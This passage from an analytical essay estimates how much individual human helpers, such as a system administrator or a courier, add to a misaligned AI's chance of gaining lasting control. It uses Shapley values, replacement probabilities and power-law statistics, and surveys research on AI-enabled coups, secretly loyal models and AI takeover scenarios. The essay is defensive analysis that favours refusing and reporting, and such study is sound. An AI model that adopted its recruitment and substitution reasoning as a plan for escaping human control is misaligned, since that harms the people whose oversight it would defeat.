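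The choice of game caused more trouble than the sampling. This analysis used only the links, without individual weights, and more than half of the 69 people received negative values. In this game, a disconnected coalition is worth nothing, so a newcomer who knows none of the members can reduce its value to zero by joining. In reality, a group can usually carry on as if that person weren't there. The 2014 version had avoided this problem by valuing a coalition by its most valuable connected part.

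Two of the four hijackers who piloted the planes also fell sharply. Ziad Jarrah went from second among the 19 to outside the top 15 among the 69, and Marwan al-Shehhi went from third to 13th, with a value less than a twentieth of the leader's. The second network was larger and had no weights, so the results don't show how much each change mattered. But a method that leaves out skills can easily miss a pilot, or a technician whom an AI needed.

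### Whether anyone tested a ranking

The best test of a ranking would be to compare it with what happened after a member was gone. Neither Husslage and colleagues nor van Campen and colleagues made that comparison. Lindelauf, Hamers and Husslage present their two cases as illustrations.

Zacarias Moussaoui ranked seventh in the 69-person network, with a value of 0.101 compared with 0.114 for the leader. The authorities had arrested him before the attacks, which went ahead anyway. This shows that a high rank is poor evidence that arresting someone will stop a plot. He may still have contributed, since he may have helped earlier or the group may have changed its plans. He is also counted as available to every coalition in the network, although he was no longer available on the day of the attacks.

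*Analysing ISIS Zerkani Network using the Shapley Value*, by Hamers, Lindelauf and Husslage, later ranked the members of the network behind the Paris attack of November 2015 and the Brussels attack of March 2016, again after the events. For a fairer test, researchers could rank the members using only what the police knew in November, then check whether losing highly ranked people over the next four months weakened the group more than losing others did. Even that test would be imperfect, because police don't choose whom to arrest at random.

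### Hindsight, missing people and chosen weights

Rankings made after an attack are also biased because investigators start with the attackers and follow their contacts. The attackers therefore tend to look well connected, and people who were equally active in abandoned plots may not appear at all. Histories of espionage and the court records of the North Korean schemes have a similar bias. Historians ask who sped up the Soviet bomb because it worked, and they know most about the spies who were caught or whose messages were decrypted.

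The list of spies is also incomplete. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Project* (2019) describes a man named Seborer, whose role stayed hidden for 70 years. Decoded Soviet messages contain cover names that nobody has matched to real people. In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists thought that perhaps ten Western scientists who had helped were still unknown.

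Each spy added to the calculation changes everyone's share. If Greenglass supplied the same information as Fuchs and Hall, each man's Shapley value falls from 3 months to 1.5, and if Seborer did too, it falls to 0.9. Counterfactual contributions can be just as sensitive. A historian who knew only about Fuchs would credit him with all 18 months, but discovering another spy who had supplied everything he did would reduce that to zero. The simulations of the hijackers' network don't test this, because they added and removed links but never people.

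Weights are a problem for historians as well as mathematicians. The 17 and 10 months in the middle case are judgements, like an analyst's decision to give one hijacker a 4 and another a 1. A historian at least has to explain the months in terms of reactors and uranium, so a critic can challenge them. A weight of 4 for "importance" is harder to challenge because it has no definite meaning. An estimate for a misaligned AI should therefore use probabilities of success or months of delay as its values.

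Two people should also set those values separately, before either sees the resulting shares, because an analyst who already thinks a chief executive is essential can choose values that confirm it. Conclusions that hold under both sets deserve the most trust. In all three versions of the 18-month example, the Soviet programme has a larger Shapley value than either spy. Whether Fuchs contributed more than Hall depends on whether his information alone would have saved more months than Hall's alone, and only the Soviet scientists who used the information could have known that.

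## When a few people account for most of the effect

When nobody can tell which helpers contributed more, the easiest estimate is the total divided by the number of helpers. Suppose that 1,000 people help an AI and together bring its success forward by 1,000 days, and that their individual contributions simply add up. The average is one day each, but if ten of them supply 530 of those days, those ten average 53 days each and the other 990 average less than half a day. Using the overall average would then overstate most people's contributions by about a factor of two while greatly understating those of the ten who contribute most.

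The average is still the right figure for a helper who doesn't know where they stand. They have a 1% chance of being one of the ten, and that chance adds 0.53 days to their expected effect, more than the 0.47 days from the other 99%. So a helper may be right to think they are probably ordinary, but that is a poor reason to expect a small effect.

### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of this kind of inequality is the Pareto distribution, also known as a power law. Everyone contributes at least some minimum m, and the share of people who contribute more than x is

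**(m/x)^a**

The exponent a controls how quickly large contributions become rare. Doubling x leaves a quarter as many people above it if a is 2 and half as many if a is 1, so a smaller exponent means more inequality. Many writers use α for a + 1, so their α of 2.16 is an a of 1.16 here.

Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives the share of the total that belongs to the top fraction q. Someone is in that group if they contribute more than the x for which (m/x)^a = q, which is m × q^(−1/a). Adding up all contributions above any x and dividing by the grand total gives (m/x)^(a − 1). Putting the two together, the top group's share is

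**q^(1 − 1/a)**

The mean contribution is m × a/(a − 1) and the median is m × 2^(1/a). The formulas for the share and the mean hold only when a is greater than 1. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of a sample tends to keep growing as the sample grows.

| Exponent a | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 20% | Median as a share of the mean | People below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
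| 1.16 | 53% | 80% | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% | 53% | 81% |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 71% | 75% |

The top row is the 80/20 rule. Nine in ten helpers in that row contribute less than the average, so a typical helper is right to think their own contribution is below average.

The 53% figure applies to a very large population. In a group of 1,000, the top ten usually account for closer to a third, because the formula includes enormous contributors who probably won't appear in a group that small.

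A person's contribution to a probability also can't exceed 100 percentage points. If the smallest contribution is 0.1 points and a is 1.16, the distribution puts about one person in 3,000 above that limit. Capping those people at 100 points lowers the top 1%'s share from 53% to 34%. Months of delay have no such limit, so extreme inequality is more plausible when the estimate is about timing.

### Evidence from ordinary work

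O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, collected output figures for 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A Pareto distribution fit the data better than a bell curve in 186 of 198 samples. Among 25,006 agricultural researchers, for example, a bell curve predicts that about 35 would have ten or more articles in leading journals, but 460 did.

A distribution can easily fit better than a bell curve, however, and the samples favoured a skewed result. The study counted only researchers with at least one article in their field's top five journals, and its data on awards include only people with a nomination. If performance in a whole profession followed a bell curve, a sample from its upper end would still contain many people near the cutoff and a few far above it. Career totals add to the inequality because some people work for longer. O'Boyle and Aguinis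 did look at single teams in single seasons, and the Pareto distribution fitted better in 84 of 94 cases, but those teams had only 9 to 30 players each.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) argue in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme results may come from how the original study measured performance. They list seven conditions for a sound measure, including that it should reflect behaviour and combine several behaviours. A count of Grammy nominations doesn't isolate the musician's behaviour, because it also depends on how other people voted.

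This criticism is serious for studying talent, but less so for estimating what a helper adds to an AI's success. A large contribution is still large if it comes from luck or from position alone, as with the insider and the ten equally able helpers. Luck does make it harder to predict who the large contributors will be.

The figures from *The Best and the Rest* also point to milder inequality than the 80/20 rule. The share of people below their group's mean was 65.8% for researchers, 67.9% for members of the US House of Representatives and 71.1% for professional basketball players. An exponent of 2 would put 75% below the mean, and the 80/20 rule's exponent of 1.16 would put 90% there. Emmy nominees were the exception, at 83.3%. The comparison is rough because articles and nominations come in whole numbers.

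A later study with one of the same authors, *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017), moved further from the power law. It compared seven distribution shapes across 229 samples and concluded that the dominant shape in 75% of the samples was probably one with an exponential tail, where very large values become rare much faster than in a power law. In a pure exponential distribution, 63% of people are below the mean and the top 1% supply only 5.6% of the total.

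Joo and colleagues associate exponential tails with people who accumulate output at different steady rates, and power laws with sudden, unpredictable jumps in output. Months of routine technical work for an AI would resemble the steady case. Approving one critical release would be more like a jump, so data on ordinary jobs may understate how unequal such contributions are.

### Evidence from harmful acts

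O'Boyle and Aguinis also examined 17 measures of bad performance in sport, such as fielding errors and yellow cards, and a Pareto distribution fit all of them better than a bell curve did. They chose sport because people in other occupations often hide the harm they do, and spies and disloyal insiders have even more reason to hide it. The largest of the three North Korean employment schemes described earlier brought in nearly three quarters of the three schemes' total money, but three cases that prosecutors chose to publicise can't establish the shape of a distribution.

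Social media provides much better data. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, followed 16,442 accounts matched to registered voters. About 16 of these accounts, or 0.1%, posted 79.8% of the links to fake news sources.

That concentration is partly because most people posted no links to fake news. Only about 6% of those who shared political links shared any from fake news sources, which is at most about 990 accounts, so the 16 were at least 1.6% of those who did. Comparing them with that smaller group is fairer for someone who has already decided to help an AI, and the effect is still far more concentrated than anything in the employment data. But posting a link takes a second, and one person can do it all day. The median heavy sharer posted 71 times a day, compared with 0.1 times for the median account. Few of the scarce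 assets a person could offer an AI can be used that often.

Terrorist attacks are closer in seriousness, although the records count deaths per attack, not deaths caused by each person. In a list of 9,101 attacks between 1968 and 2006, the average attack killed about four people, and the deadliest killed 2,749, about 7% of all the deaths. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) estimates an exponent of about 1.4 for attacks that killed at least 12 people.

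### How to fit a power law

A common way to identify a power law is to plot the data on logarithmic scales and look for a straight line. Clauset and colleagues show that this is unreliable, because several other distributions also look roughly straight. Their own procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose the cutoff m. Few quantities follow a power law all the way down, so the analyst tries each possible cutoff, fits a curve to the values above it, and keeps the cutoff that gives the smallest maximum gap between the fitted and actual cumulative distributions.
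2. Estimate the exponent from the n values above the cutoff. The formula is a = n / (the sum of ln(x/m)), with a standard error of about a/√n.
3. Test the fit. A computer generates a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law and repeats the first two steps on each. If a tenth or fewer of them fit worse than the real data, the analyst rejects the power law.
4. Compare rivals. The analyst calculates how probable the data would be under the power law and under each alternative, and checks whether the difference is too large to be chance.

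The most troublesome alternative to a power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. It tends to arise when a result is the product of many independent factors. A helper's contribution might depend on access multiplied by skill, time and luck, so a lognormal is at least as natural a guess as a power law.

A power law and a lognormal have nearly the same shape over the range that most data cover. They differ noticeably only among the very largest values, and a small sample has few or none of those. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, samples of up to about 100 values from a lognormal typically passed the test for a power law. A power law was plausible for 17 of their 24 real data sets, but they could rule out the lognormal for only one, and that one also failed the power-law test. Even the list of 9,101 attacks, of which 547 were above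 the cutoff, fits either distribution.

The choice between a Pareto and a lognormal distribution matters most for the people at the very top. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5 gives the top tenth of contributors 46% of the total, and a lognormal can be chosen to give them the same share. But the top thousandth contribute 10% of the total under the Pareto distribution and only 3% under that lognormal.

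The exponent is just as uncertain in a small group. If an analyst had figures for 20 helpers and estimated an exponent of 1.5, the range within two standard errors would be 0.8 to 2.2. The top 1%'s share could then be from 8% to nearly everything. With 100 helpers, that share could still range from 13% to 46%. Any exponent in an estimate for a misaligned AI is a judgement, so the estimate should show results for several exponents.

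### Large contributions that someone else could make

A few people can carry out most of an activity and still be easy to replace. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) found that 2,107 people, 0.3% of a panel of 664,391 voters, posted 80% of the panel's links to fake news during the 2020 election. Yet they supplied only 24.4% of the fake news available to their average follower, who would still have had about three quarters as much available if all 2,107 had stopped and nobody else had changed what they posted. Only 11.3% of their followers had no other source of fake news. Three quarters of their posts were retweets, so another account had already posted the same content.

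The main objection to inferring from heavy tails that some people are irreplaceable is that others could replace them. If the next-best person steps in, the AI loses only the difference between what the two would contribute.

For a Pareto distribution, that gap has a simple form. The part of the distribution above any given level has the same shape as the whole. If the second-best person contributes s, the best person's contribution therefore follows a Pareto distribution with minimum s and the same exponent, and it exceeds t times s with probability t^(−a). Setting that probability to one half gives the median ratio of best to second best:

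**2^(1/a)**

With an exponent of 1.16, the best person typically contributes 1.82 times as much as the runner-up, so replacing one with the other loses 45% of the best person's contribution. With an exponent of 2, the ratio is 1.41 and the loss is 29%. The loss varies a lot between groups. At 1.16, it is below 22% in a quarter of them and above 70% in another quarter. The gaps shrink quickly further down the ranking, and the tenth-best person typically contributes only about 6% more than the eleventh.

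This ratio does not depend on the size of the group, a property peculiar to power laws. In an exponential distribution, the expected gap between the best and second-best person equals the average contribution, however large the group. That gap is about 28% of the best person's expected contribution in a group of 20 but only 13% in a group of 1,000. If Joo and colleagues are right about most kinds of work, stars in large groups are easier to replace than the Pareto figures imply.

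All of this assumes that the runner-up is available. A misaligned AI may find that most of the people near the top won't help it. Suppose that a share w of the others is willing, that willingness has nothing to do with ability, and that the group is large. The median ratio of the best person to the best willing substitute is then

**(1 + 1/w)^(1/a)**

which reduces to 2^(1/a) when everyone is willing. If one person in ten is willing, the AI has to go much further down the ranking and the loss is far greater.

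The runner-up may already be working for the AI. If the AI can use ten people at once and has the ten best, it can only replace the best person with the eleventh best. The table gives the median loss in each case as a share of the best person's contribution.

| Who steps in | a = 1.16 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second-best person | 45% | 37% | 29% |
| The best of the willing, if one in ten is willing | 87% | 80% | 70% |
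| The eleventh best, because the others are already helping | 90% | 84% | 74% |

The exponent is hard to estimate, but it affects the loss less than how many people are willing. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.16 raises the loss by 16 or 17 percentage points in each row. The loss rises by about 40 points when, instead of a willing runner-up, there is a group in which only one person in ten is willing.

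### When unequal contributions make someone a key person

Being the best matters when the AI's chance of success rises with the quality or amount of the help. In the first worked example, the gap between p1 and p0 was 0.30 and r was 0.8, so the person contributed 6 points. If the person is the best available, the exponent is 1.16, and the chance of success rises in proportion to output, then the AI would lose 45% of the 30 points, or 13.5 points, by relying on a willing runner-up instead. The person's contribution becomes 6 + 0.8 × 13.5, or about 17 points. As before, weighting r by quality would count this loss twice.

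Many tasks, however, only need to be done adequately. If the second-best technician can make a repair that works, the AI loses nothing by using that technician, even if the best one is twice as fast. The same is true of approving a release or opening a door. Heavy-tailed output in ordinary work is no evidence that a person is hard to replace for these tasks. That depends on how many willing people can do them.

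Heavy tails also barely change the estimate for an ordinary helper. Someone in the middle of the distribution will probably have a substitute who is about as good, and half the time a better one. The extra term is therefore close to zero, which leaves only the chance that nobody steps in. Even when contributions are very unequal, a recruit can still use the excuse that someone else would have done the work, provided that the recruit really is typical.

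People often can't tell whether they are among the few who account for most of the effect. The only manager who can approve a release knows that the position is unusual, but one of 500 engineers may not know that a forgotten permission makes their help worth more than everyone else's. An organisation deciding whom to supervise has the same difficulty, but it can limit what any one person can do without knowing who matters most. In a simulation by Grinberg and colleagues, capping every account at 20 political links a day removed 32% of the content from fake news sources and affected only 1% of what people who weren't heavy sharers posted.

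## A complete estimate, and how it changes as AI improves

People can work through the estimate for their own role to see whether they are among the few who matter. In this invented example, a misaligned AI has offered a system administrator a reward for helping it. The estimate compares the AI's chance of gaining lasting control within two years if the administrator accepts with its chance if the administrator quietly refuses.

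The estimate starts with the AI's chance of success if the role is empty, because people most often forget this number. Suppose the AI has two other routes to success, with a 3% and a 2% chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.05. With the administrator's help, the AI's chance of success rises to 0.30. If the administrator refuses, the chance that another holder of the role complies is 0.4.

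If the administrator quietly refuses, the AI's chance of success is therefore 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15. The administrator's help doubles this to 0.30. With the AI as the only other participant, the administrator's Shapley value is half of the 0.15 increase, or 0.075.

Suppose the administrator refuses to help and also warns colleagues, and the warning halves the AI's chance of success from 0.15 to 0.075. That chance is 0.225 lower than if the administrator had helped.

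The AI also needs a courier. That role is just as necessary as the administrator's, but its r is 0.99. The courier therefore contributes 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, or a quarter of a percentage point, which is one sixtieth of the administrator's 0.15. A courier who noticed something odd could do more by reporting it. If the report cut the AI's remaining chance of success by only a twentieth, refusing and reporting would lower that chance by 1.7 percentage points in total, seven times as much as refusing alone.

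The ratio of sixty depends only on the two replacement probabilities, because both roles have the same gap, which cancels out. If the courier's r were 0.999, the ratio would be 600. If it were 0.90 and the administrator's were 0.8, the ratio would be two. The administrator matters more in all three cases, so we can be much more confident in the ranking than in the ratio.

### Putting ranges on the inputs

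The range for r below is the one given earlier for specialised roles, and the other two ranges are invented. The last two columns show the administrator's contribution when one input changes and the others stay at their best guesses.

| Input | Low | Best guess | High | Contribution at the low value | Contribution at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement probability, r | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20 points | 5 points |
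| Chance with the role filled, p1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 9 points | 21 points |
| Chance with the role empty, p0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 16.8 points | 9 points |

The replacement probability, r, changes the contribution most, by 15 points, but only because it is the least certain input. Changing r by 0.1 changes the contribution by 2.5 points, while changing p1 by 0.1 changes it by 6. A day's work on this estimate would therefore be most useful if it went into narrowing r, by finding out how many colleagues hold the same credentials and how likely they would be to help.

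A rough way to combine the ranges is to give each best guess a probability of one half and each low or high value a probability of one quarter, then calculate the contribution for all 27 combinations. The average contribution is 13 points and the median is 12. Both are below the original 15 because the ranges for r and p0 extend further above their best guesses than below them. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from about 3 to 22 points. The extremes are 1 and 30 points, each with a probability of 1 in 64.

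This method treats the inputs as independent, but they probably aren't. A more capable AI would be more likely to succeed with the administrator (p1), to succeed without the administrator (p0) and to find a replacement (r). The contribution is 14 points if all three inputs are low and 5 points if all three are high. A high p1 makes the administrator matter more, but it tends to come with a high p0 and a high r, which make the administrator matter less.

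The result could be stated as: "Compared with quiet refusal, the administrator's help adds about 13 percentage points to the AI's chance of gaining lasting control within two years, probably between 3 and 22. The biggest uncertainty is whether a colleague would help instead." The report should also give the date and name the AI system, because a new model can change every input.

It also helps to give the value at which the conclusion would change. With p1 and p0 at their best guesses, r would have to be above 0.96 for the administrator's contribution to fall below one point. An administrator who says "someone else would do it" can then ask whether another holder is really that likely to comply.

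### Common errors

An analyst who studies one person closely can easily forget that the AI has other routes to success. This mistake usually shows up as a p0 of exactly zero. In the administrator's case the error would be small, because the other routes are unlikely to work. If they had a 60% chance of working, the administrator's route would matter only in the other 40% of cases, and ignoring the other routes would make the gap look two and a half times its actual size.

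The analyst also has to decide whether the AI can try several routes or must choose one. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) compares these assumptions for an autocrat who can erode a democracy by legal means or attack it openly. If the autocrat can try both, the chance of success is the chance that at least one works. If the autocrat has to choose, it is the chance that the more promising one works. An AI that runs many copies of itself can more easily try several routes at once, unless a failed attempt would give it away.

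Another error is to treat r as fixed when many people might refuse. A sign of this error is that an analyst cites the same r to every holder as a reason their refusal won't matter. Suppose the administrator is one of twenty, and r is 0.4 because each of the other nineteen has about a 1 in 38 chance of helping. If half of those who would have helped change their minds, r falls to 0.22 and the administrator's contribution rises from 15 to 19 points. If all twenty refuse, the AI's chance falls to 0.05, so together they can lower it by 25 points.

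Analysts can also count the scarcity of substitutes twice. Suppose a substitute has a 50% chance of stepping in and would be only 80% as useful. The quality-weighted r is then 0.4, which gives the correct contribution of 15 points. An analyst who uses that r and then adds a separate term for the weak substitute gets about 17 points. The reverse error is to include other willing administrators in both p0 and r, which raises p0 to 0.15 and cuts the estimate to 9 points. Analysts can spot both errors by checking whether they have given the same reason for two different inputs.

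The last error is to conclude from one refusal that the AI is blocked. A risk estimate that drops to nearly zero after somebody says no is a sign of this error. The administrator's refusal leaves the AI with half of its original chance of success and reveals little about whether the colleagues would help. In the earlier example, where either 2% or 18% of administrators would help, one refusal lowers the chance that at least one of the other nineteen would help from 65% to only 62%.

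### When the AI can do without the administrator

Suppose a better model raises the AI's chance of success without the administrator from 0.05 to 0.28, while p1 stays at 0.30 and r at 0.4. The gap shrinks to 0.02 and the contribution falls from 0.15 to 0.012, so the excuse that "my help makes no difference" is much closer to the truth.

The situation is nonetheless more dangerous, because the AI's chance of success after a quiet refusal has risen from 0.15 to 0.288. A warning that still halved this remaining chance would now lower it by 14.4 percentage points, up from 7.5. Warnings may work less well against a stronger AI, but even a warning that cut the remaining chance by only a twentieth would lower it more than the refusal did.

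The fall to 0.012 depends on the better model improving only at replacing the administrator. A model that also improved at everything else would raise p1 too.

| What has changed | p1 | p0 | Administrator's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0.05 | 15 points |
| The AI can replace the administrator | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.2 points |
| The AI is better at everything except what the administrator supplies | 0.60 | 0.10 | 30 points |
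| The AI is better at both | 0.60 | 0.28 | 19.2 points |
| The AI will almost certainly win | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.2 points |

In the third row, the AI is more capable and the administrator matters twice as much as before, because the administrator is now the main thing the AI lacks. A person's contribution can therefore rise for years and then fall suddenly when the AI acquires the last asset it needed.

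Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, describes this kind of decline in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks how much output an industry would lose if every human in it stopped working. So far, every major sector would lose 100%, because farm machines, for example, would sit idle without people. She uses "adequacy" for the point where the loss first drops below 100%. At parity, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans would. At supremacy, removing the humans would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner can at best defer to the computer on every move.

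On this measure, the AI loses 83% of its chance of success if the administrator's role is empty in the original case, and 7% after the improvement. Cotra has used a loss of less than 25% as her threshold for full automation of AI research. A loss of exactly 25% would put p0 at 0.225 and the administrator's contribution at 4.5 points. The comparison is loose because her threshold involves removing everyone from an industry, while this estimate involves removing one person from a plan.

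Experiments on people working with AI show a similar pattern for skill. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 studies and found that people and AI together performed on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives their figures by relative ability. When the person was better than the AI, working together improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over the person alone, but when the AI was better, adding the person reduced it by 0.54. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from October, puts the average loss at 0.35, although results varied widely between studies.

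A skilled helper's contribution could therefore become negative once the AI is better at the task, at least if the AI has to take the helper's advice. An AI that can ignore bad advice would lose little. But these experiments measured judgement and performance, and an administrator may contribute mainly through their authority. They can still be the only one able to approve a change, even if the AI knows more than they do about every system.

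### How long the AI needs people at all

Even an AI that needs no administrator may need people to keep its power stations running and its chips in production. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, disagree about how long this dependence will last. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could maintain and expand themselves if every human died. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He notes that sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago and still haven't.

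Cotra also proposes a weaker milestone, in which about a thousand people do unskilled physical work while the AI tells them what to do through earpieces. Lee thinks an AI could direct willing people this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions. The jobs are spread across the world, and a mine in Chile, for example, needs workers on site.

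We can't infer much about one person's contribution from either number, because an AI that can direct anyone can easily replace most workers. The exceptions are people whose knowledge isn't written down. Lee mentions workers in Taiwan's chip factories who know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. He thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable AI could also rediscover it by trial and error. If she is right, these specialists won't stay important for long.

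Their disagreement matters less if the AI can gain control before it can do without people. In another Planned Obsolescence post, from January 2026, Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could take over and stay in control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. She also expects a period when nobody can tell how irreplaceable the few remaining human workers are.

### Rulers who no longer need supporters

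Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the best-known argument that AI could remove the need for human supporters in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues that even dictators have depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, whose ability to refuse has limited what rulers could do. If AI systems loyal to one person did all of these people's work, that limit would disappear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) make much the same point about dictators' coalitions and the staff of security services.

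The argument is strongest for keeping power. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. The government needed those people's cooperation for the country to function, but a ruler with enough capable AI systems might not.

Separate estimates for each soldier would miss this change. A soldier with an r of 0.99 and a gap of 0.25 contributes a quarter of a percentage point, and replacing that soldier with a robot only reduces this to zero. But if all the soldiers had refused together, they could have removed the whole 25 points, and automation takes away that joint power.

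How soon this could happen is less certain. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields and can also do physical work, and two of its three main risk factors require wide deployment in governments and armed forces. AI has come closer to that level of expertise since April 2025, as the Hugging Face break-in showed for hacking, but it has progressed much less in physical work. Humanoid robots are still limited to demonstrations and repetitive factory jobs. Davidson himself doubts that anyone could easily control a whole automated military, because it would contain hundreds of different AI systems that contractors and security staff had checked.

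*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian governments less secure. AI agents have no feelings or fear of punishment that a ruler could exploit, so "machine loyalty" isn't real loyalty. This is a good reason for a ruler to hesitate to rely on AI, but it should reassure the public much less, because an AI that stops obeying its ruler may be pursuing goals that the public would also reject.

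The 2026 post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* makes the narrower claim that models like Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, reduce the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption. This is convincing when applied to technical specialists, whose skills become less scarce. But in the post's own scenario, the group still relies on existing political, bureaucratic or security relationships to claim authority afterwards, and the model doesn't make those relationships any less scarce.

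A smaller group can also make its remaining members more important. Suppose a plot needs an official and ten specialists, and each specialist agrees with probability 0.8. All ten agree only 11% of the time, so the official's choice usually makes no difference. If an AI replaces nine of them, the plot needs only one specialist, who agrees 80% of the time, and the official's contribution is more than seven times as large.

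### An AI acting for itself

Forethought's main scenarios begin with a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company, who already has authority. A president can demand that military AI systems follow presidential orders and defend that demand in public. Davidson notes that such a leader does everything "in plain sight". A misaligned AI holds no office, so people must give it authority, deliberately or through ordinary deployment, or it must manage without any. The argument that a ruler could do without supporters therefore doesn't show that an AI could succeed without a ruler's help.

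The technical obstacles also differ, because a human leader needs AI systems that really are loyal, while a misaligned AI only has to appear loyal. Davidson nevertheless expects people to be able to build secretly loyal AIs before AIs can hide goals of their own, because a company could use a million AIs to train a model to pass particular tests. A model with its own hidden goals would have to work out how to pass them without that help. If he is right, human rulers may stop needing supporters some time before a misaligned AI does.

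The two cases can also merge. Forethought warns that people might attempt a coup with AI systems they wrongly believe to be loyal, and hold power only until those systems take it. In an online discussion of the report *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter describes how a misaligned AI could gain influence by offering greedy people more power. Another suggests that it might keep using people for some time after a coup. A leader in this position would be a holder with a very low r, unknowingly helping the AI.

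Rules also affect how fast human contributions decline. Forethought recommends that different human teams control different stages of AI development, even after AI could do all the work, and that no one person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Where such rules hold, people remain necessary even if AI is able to do their jobs.

### Why the same people may matter most early

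The administrator's contribution fell from 15 points to 1.2 because p0 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. If p0 rose because the AI's makers improved it, no administrator caused the change. But p0 may have risen because an earlier administrator gave the AI lasting access. If r is 0.4 and nobody would help later, that earlier administrator's contribution is 0.6 × (0.28 − 0.05) = 0.138, or 13.8 points. Most of the original 15 points then belong to the earlier administrator, whose help left the later one little to add.

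The early contribution is smaller if the AI could recover from an early refusal. Suppose it would have a 0.4 chance of finding a helper later, whether or not it already had the access. The early administrator then contributes 8.3 points, which is still about seven times as much as the later one.

Early help can matter even more inside an AI company, because one generation of models may help build the next. Forethought explains how hidden loyalties could pass from model to model this way, and Davidson's interview describes the people who shape a model's goals as especially well placed. A person might affect every later system by letting a misaligned model influence its successors, but would add little by helping only after those systems were in use.

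The main objection is that organisations may hand over the same access for ordinary business reasons, as many already have. If there were a 90% chance that the company would soon let the AI run the system anyway, the early administrator's 13.8 points would shrink to 1.4, plus whatever the AI gained from getting access sooner. An early AI is also weaker, so defenders have a better chance of noticing the access and revoking it before it leads to anything. Early help therefore matters most when the access is hard to revoke and nobody would otherwise have granted it.
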